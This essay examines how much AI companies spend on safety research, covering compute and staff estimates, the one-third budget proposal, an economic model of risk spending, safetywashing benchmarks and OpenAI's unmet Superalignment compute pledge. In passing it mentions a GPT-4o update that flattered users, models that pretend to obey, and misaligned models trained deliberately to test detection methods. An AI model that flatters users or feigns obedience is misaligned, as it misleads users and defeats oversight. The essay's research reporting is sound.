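# Industry money for AI safety research and the early involvement of outsiders in AI development

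## Who pays for AI safety research, and why timing matters

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes testing, monitoring and alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. A few large companies do both, but they put far more into capability. Many researchers want a larger share to go to safety, and some have asked for a third of research budgets. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once promised safety research a fifth of its computing power. A related argument is for early involvement, which means giving researchers, regulators and the public access to a system, or a say in it, while its developers can still change the design easily.

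Support for more safety work is broad, at least in principle. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Of those surveyed, 72% said the field should give safety research a higher priority. This result doesn't show how much money they had in mind or who they thought should provide it.

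### Sorting safety from capability

Some work is easy to classify as safety or capability research. OpenAI has trained AI agents to report their own misbehaviour, which is safety research, while training a larger model on more data to solve harder mathematics problems is capability research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common step in building chatbots, makes a model both safer and more useful. People compare pairs of answers from the model and mark the better one. A second model learns from those marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer then adjusts the first model until its answers get high scores from the second. The trained model is less likely to insult users or explain how to make a weapon. It also follows instructions better, so more people will pay for it. The extra usefulness is a capability spillover, a gain in capability that safety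 research produces as a side effect.

A company's safety total can therefore depend heavily on how it classifies human feedback. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, puts human feedback under "immediate product safety", along with filters and defences against misuse, and separates it from longer-range work such as studying a model's inner mechanisms. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their chips, and they devote a whole supplement to where capability research ends.

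The chips matter because much of the money goes on compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run their models.

### What the figures measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for the research group Epoch AI. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's commitments to future compute at roughly $800 billion.

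There is one published estimate of how much compute goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

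This is the closest thing to a direct measure of safety spending, but it is still not very close. It covers one week at one company, which made the estimate itself, and it leaves out salaries because it counts only compute. Multiplying the $10 billion by 6% would not give a safety budget either, because the $10 billion covers all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Some safety costs are also not research, so a count of safety research would leave them out. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

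Publications are easier for outsiders to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Anthropic's safety share had fallen steadily since 2021, while OpenAI's had risen and DeepMind's had risen slightly. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the evidence for ranking them is weak.

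The method has larger problems than sample size. It counts a short blog post the same as a year's work by a large team. Readers who commented on Finke's study pointed out that it left out a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work, and that DeepMind does a lot of ordinary science, which inflates the non-safety count. They also noted that laboratories rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. This makes safety look like a larger share of the work than it is, and is probably the most serious problem for anyone trying to estimate spending.

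The best-known figure for safety staffing is a rough estimate by a journalist, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The workforce figure includes people who do no research, so safety's share of researchers must be higher than 3.4%, provided most of the 373 are researchers. There is also no good way to include an engineer who works on safety one day a week in this count.

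The companies could settle the matter but have been reluctant to. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff were on each safety research team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+", but the team it described works on product safety, such as filters and defences against misuse. Disclosure in general has been getting worse, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average company score on an index of transparency about large models fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and compute was among the major gaps in disclosure.

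This evidence suggests that the safety share is in single digits, at least for compute and staff. Figures of 3% or 6% would have to be very wrong for the true share to be a third.

### Why a company might spend too little

Economists have a standard reason to expect companies to underspend on AI safety research. A company that does this work bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to the public, since most of the people an AI accident might hurt are not the company's shareholders. Rivals also get some of the benefit, because they can copy published methods and they avoid the public distrust that an accident at any one company would bring on them all.

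Suppose a safety project costs *c* and lowers the expected harm from a company's models by *B*, and the company would have borne only a fraction *s* of that harm. A company that considers only its own finances will pay for the project if *sB* is greater than *c*, but society would want it done whenever *B* is greater than *c*. Projects that cost more than *sB* but less than *B* therefore go undone. For example, suppose a $10 million project would prevent $100 million of expected harm, 5% of which would have fallen on the company. Society would gain far more than the project costs, but the company would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million.

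Competition makes *c* larger, because staff and chips used for safety are not helping the company keep up with its rivals. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mowshowitz sees the same conflict in Anthropic's share filing. In his reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Companies write such filings to warn investors of everything that might go wrong, including competition, so the statements about rivals should be read with that in mind. Still, a company that would slow down if its competitors did, but won't do so alone, is behaving as the argument predicts.

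One reply is that companies gain from safe products, so *s* is larger than it looks. Customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, and injured people sue. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's acceptance of a 20% overhead for monitoring suggests that this reply has some merit, since a company is unlikely to accept that much overhead for show.

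But the reply is strong only where customers notice a fault or a court can trace an injury to a product, not where the harm is remote, would fall on everyone at once, or would come from a model that nobody has built yet. Even product safety can conflict with quality. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training that improved a model in one respect, such as safety, made it worse in another, such as accuracy. The underspending argument therefore applies mainly to long-range research, and I find no good answer to it there in what companies have disclosed. The argument supports spending more, but it doesn't show whether the right share is 10% or 50%.

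If a company did spend more on safety research, it would have to take the compute from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. Those starting risks are assumptions, so the comparison between rules is more useful. The rule that took compute only from customers came within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research.

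### The case for involving outsiders early

Money decides how much safety work a company does. Early involvement concerns who takes part and when, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The harms of a new system are hard to foresee while its developers are still designing it.
2. The design is hard to change once the system is in use.
3. Outsiders see things that developers miss.
4. Developers will act on what outsiders tell them.
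5. Therefore outsiders should take part while the design is still cheap to change.

The argument needs all four premises. If late changes were easy, everyone could wait to see what went wrong. If outsiders saw nothing new, hiring more testers would work just as well. And if developers ignored outsiders' advice, its timing would make no difference.

The difficulty of foreseeing harm is a reason to involve outsiders early, but it also weakens the case for doing so, because they may foresee as little as the developers do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. He recalled a British royal commission from the early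 days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

Collingridge wanted people to keep their options open and choose technologies they could easily correct later, rather than try harder to predict. Involving outsiders early is a different remedy, and it only makes sense if they know things the developers don't. For instance, a patient may know how people really take a medicine long before any trial data exist.

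Developers may also ignore outside advice, because the incentives that hold down safety spending also discourage them from taking advice that would delay a product. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group. If executives can overrule a group inside the company, an outside adviser has less assurance that they will follow its advice.

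### Do late fixes cost more?

The premise that late changes are expensive has been seriously tested in ordinary software, where engineers have long believed that an error costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a system. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to a 1981 textbook and related works by the engineer Barry Boehm. The textbook drew on data from large 1970s projects, and its best-known curve shows costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery.

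The belief is popular all the same. In a small survey, working engineers agreed more strongly with a version of it than with any of ten other supposed laws of software. The law that they and a group of researchers liked least was that developers are unsuited to test their own code, which does not bode well for outsiders hoping for a hearing. (Only 17 engineers and 7 researchers rated that one.)

For the main test, Menzies and colleagues used records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The typical project had a team of six and lasted about two months. Developers logged their time by the minute and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each round of review or testing by the number of defects handled in that round. They then compared defects that arose in the same phase to see whether those removed later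 had taken longer.

Most types of error did not take significantly longer to deal with when they were found later. A typical design error took 11 minutes at design review and 13 minutes at system testing, near the end of the project. The time for errors in the requirements, the statement of what the software should do, rose from 13 minutes at first review to 24 at system testing, but times varied so much that the difference could have been chance. The only statistically significant increase was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes at the first review and 24 when they weren't found until programmers tested individual units of code. That is a threefold increase, far less than a hundredfold.

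This finding has limited bearing on AI. The records stop at delivery, whereas concerns about AI are largely about systems already in use. The researchers answer that older studies found steep rises well before delivery, so the effect should have appeared in their data if it were general. That is a fair reply about software, but the effort of fixing defects after release remains unmeasured. The projects were also small, and all the teams followed a disciplined method developed by the institute that employed two of the four authors. Teams that choose such a method may be better than most at keeping late fixes quick, which would be a selection effect. A defect that takes ten minutes to fix is also much smaller than the problems that would call for a regulator.

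The study does undermine the idea that late change is always ruinously expensive. The cost seems to depend on the tools and on how the developers have organised the work, much as Collingridge thought. AI companies can make some late fixes easily. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter users too much. This works when the earlier version was sound and the company still controls every copy. It does not help if every version has the fault or if other people have already downloaded the model.

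## The call to spend a third of research budgets on safety

The best-known proposal for funding AI safety research is to give it a third of research and development budgets. Scientists proposed this twice in one week of October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit. A group of Chinese and Western researchers met from 18 to 20 October at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and produced a statement. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among those behind it. The statement asked leading developers for "a minimum spending commitment of one third" of their AI research and development, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. It also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion.

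*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the version that people usually cite, came out a few days later, on 24 October. It called on large technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into "ensuring safety and ethical use", which it described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Its 24 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate, which helped the paper get coverage in the general press. Insurance Journal (2023) led its report with the one-third figure. *Science* published a revised version in 2024 that kept the demand and added an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

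The wording is a little odd, because a company that spends a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capability spends twice as much on capability, which is hardly comparable. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to research that was neither.

The proposal counts a wide range of work towards the third. Bengio and colleagues wanted research on supervising models that can produce false but convincing answers, making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and understanding their inner workings. They also included tests for dangerous abilities and preparation for problems that so far exist only in theory, such as a model that pretends to obey. "Inclusive AI development" was also on their list, and covers reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many groups that AI will affect. Its inclusion and the phrase "ethical use" make the category broader than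 safety research usually is.

They gave three main reasons. First, capability was advancing quickly, and companies had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Second, some safety problems were unlikely to go away just because models became more capable, so somebody had to work on them directly. Third, the work had to start before the danger was obvious. They wrote that the world had taken decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

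These are reasons to spend much more than companies do now, but they would support spending a quarter or a half of research budgets just as well as a third. The paper contains no calculation that leads to a third. The figure is best read as a round number that a large group of prominent people could agree on.

No company or government appears to have adopted the proposal. The closest commitment, OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, came before the paper. Hinton doubted that companies would set aside a third voluntarily, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He thought they might not object if all of them had to do it, since it would be equally hard for everyone. By then he was talking about a third of computing power rather than a third of a budget that also pays salaries. He repeated the figure in a later interview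 with CBS News. CBS asked the AI companies it had mentioned how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none of them gave a number.

### How an economist would set the amount

A more principled way to choose an amount is to ask what reducing the risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to do this with a standard economic model. The details here come from his March 2025 draft.

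The model has one typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI and consumes the rest, *c*. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years. The person survives it with probability 1 − *δ*(*x*), where *δ* is the risk and falls as *x* rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a value *V* and a discount *β* because they lie in the future. The person therefore chooses *x* to maximise

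*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

where *u* is the satisfaction that consumption brings. At the best choice, an extra dollar does as much good spent on safety as it does spent on consumption, so *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives a more convenient form:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, so the left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption.

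Jones first fills in the formula with rough numbers that he considers cautious. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that 1% more spending lowers it by 0.01% of its level. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and average consumption was $56,000 in 2023, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Since *s* is small, *s* / (1 − *s*) is almost equal to *s*, so *s* is about 1.8% of GDP.

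The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness of 0.01 with a curve on which each additional dollar achieves less. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and half of that risk would remain no matter how much was spent. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The period lasts ten years, and the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is far above the 1.8% from the rough calculation, mainly because effectiveness at that point on the curve is 0.275, over 27 times the fixed value of 0.01.

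Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way, as these results from Jones show:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
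| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk, because the formula multiplies the two. If spending is much more effective than in the baseline, the best amount to spend falls, because less money can achieve most of the possible reduction in risk.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges around the baseline. The starting risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%.

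The best spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model this happens, roughly, when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, *W* would be a tenth as large and the left side would be 0.3. Spending would also be pointless if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

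### A problem with the percentages

The baseline result looks wrong when converted into dollars. A person who gives up 15.8% of $56,000 in annual consumption for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones says that eliminating a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, so it is hard to see how paying $88,000 to remove a third of that risk could be the best choice.

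The cause seems to be a mismatch in time periods. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. If it included all ten years of lost consumption, the best level of spending in the baseline case would be zero. The starting risk would have to be 10% instead of 1% for the best level to return to 15.8%. The rough calculation has the same mismatch, so its 1.8% is better read as a total to spread over the decade than as a yearly rate.

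This doesn't show that heavy spending is a mistake. A risk of 10% is high, but it is within the range of expert opinion. In the survey by Grace and colleagues that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions did not limit the risk to the next ten years. Giving weight to future generations would also raise the best amount to spend. But the model does not support the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify spending several per cent of GDP every year. Jones still made a similar claim in an interview with Gilson (2026), saying the right amount was at least 1% of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

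### From a share of GDP to a share of a budget

Even with the units corrected, the model could not show that a company should spend a third of its research budget on safety, because it includes neither companies nor research budgets. It estimates the share of total output that a whole society should give up. That sacrifice need not all be research spending. Jones compares it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost about 4% of GDP by staying at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The equivalent for AI might include income lost by developing it more slowly.

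Calculating a company's share from the model's answer also requires knowing how much of society's safety spending AI companies should pay for and how large their research budgets are. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP at the time. Suppose all of this was research and society ought to spend 1% of GDP on safety. Paying for all of that safety spending would take the companies' entire research budget, and paying for a third of it would take a third. One-third is therefore a possible answer, but it depends on a prior decision about how much the companies should pay.

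Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that Jones does not say who would pay for the research. If governments did, each would bear the full cost of work that protects everyone, and would be tempted to leave it to the others. Companies face the same temptation. A vaccine programme is different, because a government can give the first doses to its own citizens.

Chevalier uses asteroid defence to test how much governments will pay for this kind of protection. She estimates that American spending on it lowered the chance of a strike wiping out the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a cost of $3 billion on a generous estimate. That is roughly $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the value in Jones's model. Only 9% of American adults in a 2023 poll thought NASA should not do this work. Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction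 than about the same number of separate deaths, or may have trouble understanding very small probabilities.

The comparison is a good guide to what governments are likely to spend, but a poor guide to what they should spend. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think this case doesn't require accepting longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. If they are right, governments also spend too little on asteroids.

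### Whether the field could use the money

Some critics of a large set-aside say there are too few safety researchers to spend the money well. At Anthropic, raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third would be a more than fivefold increase. Olson counted only about 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories. If the number of qualified researchers grows slowly, much of a sudden increase in funding would go to higher salaries for the same people or to projects that were not worth funding before.

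One reply is that much of the money would buy compute, which existing researchers could use to run larger experiments and test more models. This is true up to a point, but five times as many chips with the same number of people will probably produce fewer than five times as many useful results, because somebody still has to think of the experiments and interpret them. Gan's model leaves this out by assuming that compute alone builds up safety knowledge.

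A better reply is that the supply of researchers isn't fixed. People who do capability research have many of the skills that safety research needs, and they work in the same buildings. A company that had to spend a third of its budget on safety would have a strong reason to move some of them to safety work. That would take time, which is a reason to raise the share over several years. The 2023 paper set no timetable. Jones's model can't be used to choose the pace either, because in it a given total of spending removes the same amount of risk whether it is spread over five years or twenty.

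The objection therefore seems right about a jump to one-third next year, but much weaker if one-third is an eventual target. The proposal leaves open the factual question of how quickly the field could grow.

### Whether the money would buy safety

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. Engineers can test a method for deflecting asteroids, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier notes that the technology for reducing AI risk is much less well defined. In Jones's model, the share of risk that spending a year's GDP would remove is a guess, and it ranges from 0 to 99% in his simulations.

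A lot of spending can be justified even if it might achieve nothing, as long as it also has some chance of working very well. This is why the simulated average is well above zero even though a third of the runs give zero. But that average is based on guesses and is only as reliable as they are. It makes more sense to use some early spending to find out what works, and to increase it if the results are good.

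Some evidence suggests that targeted safety work is effective. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced the agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would have. This is encouraging for faults that researchers can already observe. It is much weaker evidence for the value of research into controlling systems more capable than any that now exist, which is where the case for extra money is strongest.

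Safety research may also speed up the advances in AI that it is meant to guard against. Research on "scalable oversight", which aims to let people supervise an AI that does things they don't fully understand, is a better example of this capability spillover than the usual one, human feedback training, because it began with a concern about future systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers increasingly used the term for methods that check a model's reasoning step by step and make it better at mathematics. A company could fund such work from its safety budget and get a stronger model.

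The usual reply is that spillover should be weighed against the safety gained. A project that makes models much safer and slightly more capable is still worth doing, and funders can favor such projects, including work on detecting deception. But a set-aside doesn't encourage companies to choose this way. If two projects both qualify as safety, a company has a commercial reason to choose the one with more spillover. Gan finds that spillovers can also change what a fixed safety share costs, so anyone setting such a share would want to know about them first.

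### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

A company that had to reach a third could also do so without changing any of its work. If it spent 5% of its research budget on long-range safety, 15% on training models with human feedback and 15% on reducing factual errors, it could call all of this safety and report 35%. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They say it happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything from a safety team is safety research.

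Their study tested whether common safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure anything separate from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine these into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean the order was identical, 0% that there was no relation, and −100% that the order was reversed.

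| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
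| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than many capability benchmarks tracked each other. A company could raise its score on either by training a bigger model. But more capable models were also more prone to flattery and had more dangerous knowledge, so ordinary progress won't help with those problems.

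One possible weakness is that newer and larger models usually get more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. Ren and colleagues partly answer this with results for base models, which haven't yet been trained to be chatbots. Among these models, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability. A property can be highly correlated with capability and still be important. Truthful models are better than untruthful ones, but if truthfulness improves with capability anyway, the case for spending money reserved for safety on it is weak.

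*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. It tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The main R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the fraction of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score was also easy to game, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

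These findings support the suspicion that a company could choose whichever measure favors it. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models in different orders, so a company that did well on one might do badly on another. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues tested only nine models, so results from small samples, including those of the earlier study, should be treated with caution.

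Better benchmarks would help, but no benchmark can settle how much of a budget counts as safety research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on how people use a system and the harm it could do, as well as its test performance. By that standard, GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that could not have helped anyone design a weapon. Much of the research that the one-third proposal was meant to fund, such as work on how models work internally, also had no established benchmark for Ren and colleagues to study.

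An auditor would therefore have to look at each project and decide whether the company would have done it anyway to sell its product. Under that rule, studying whether models hide their intentions would probably count as safety research, but reducing factual errors probably would not. Applying the rule strictly would make it much harder to relabel product work as safety research. It might also exclude some of the work on bias and present-day harms that Bengio and colleagues wanted to count, since companies have commercial reasons to do some of it.

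## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made its promise on 5 July 2023, three months before the one-third proposal, in *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post about a new research team. The company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years for research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

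The phrase "secured to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and excluded anything it bought later. Leike wrote at the time that this share "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and the *New Yorker* later put its potential value at more than a billion dollars.

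### The team's plan

OpenAI expected training with human feedback to fail on a system much smarter than people, because people couldn't reliably judge its answers. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that research.

The team planned to build the first automated researcher in three steps. It would train the system on tasks that people find hard to assess, using other AI systems to help assess them, and study how well the training carried over to tasks nobody could supervise. It would then run automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's inner workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether those checks caught them. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, with evidence good enough to convince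 other researchers, though it admitted it might not succeed.

Compute mattered more to this plan than to most safety research, because machines would eventually do much of the work.

### Refused requests and departures

The public learned in May 2024 that the team had struggled to get its chips. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for *Fortune*, Kahn (2024) relied on about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team's compute never came close to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave the team an ordinary compute budget, reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made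 the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt led to his return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But one source said the shortages had been there from the start. If so, OpenAI never budgeted for the promise, and the boardroom fight only worsened the shortages.

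Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, within days of each other. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people and was less than a year old, and moved its members to other jobs within the company. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't address the 20%.

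In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that the team had received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, according to the article, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The blogger thezvi quotes the article's main passages in *OpenAI #16*.

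Every figure for what the team received comes from people whom the journalists did not name. The two groups of sources may also overlap, so the second report is not necessarily independent confirmation of the first. Most of them probably sympathised with the team. They also had good reasons to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said he hadn't known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it.)

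Leike's on-the-record account supports theirs, but he gave no percentage. OpenAI knows how it allocated its chips and could have answered the reports with a figure, but its recorded replies don't include one. The team therefore seems very likely to have received much less than a fifth, though the exact share is uncertain.

### How much was a fifth?

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the wording allows very different amounts. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

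The differences between readings of the promise widen as OpenAI's compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the total grew 3.3-fold every year. After *t* years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 20% / 3.3^*t* of the total, or about 6% after one year and under 2% after two. The table compares this with other readings, and its first row shows what many people took the promise to mean.

| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
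|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, however much it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

At the same growth rate, OpenAI's total computing power would have been about 2.7 times its 2023 level when the team closed in May 2024. A fifth of the 2023 amount would then have been 7.4% of the total, so a team with 1–2% was getting far too little. But if OpenAI owed only 5% of the 2023 amount each year, the team's share should have been 1.9% in May 2024, and it might have been getting roughly that much by then. Under the last reading, it was getting more than OpenAI owed it.

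Even a clear percentage would not have settled what to count. Older chips do fewer calculations per hour than newer ones, so a fifth of the chips could provide much less than a fifth of the computing power.

### The promise gets broader

In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its promise to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what percentage safety research received if not. The wording was unfortunate because OpenAI could avoid giving a percentage by answering yes.

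Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added in the letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts across the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

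Kwon's letter still referred to the compute that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, while Altman left that limit out. Taken literally, Altman's version promised a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would have grown to 3.3 times as much in a year at the illustrative growth rate. But both men now counted any kind of safety work toward the promise.

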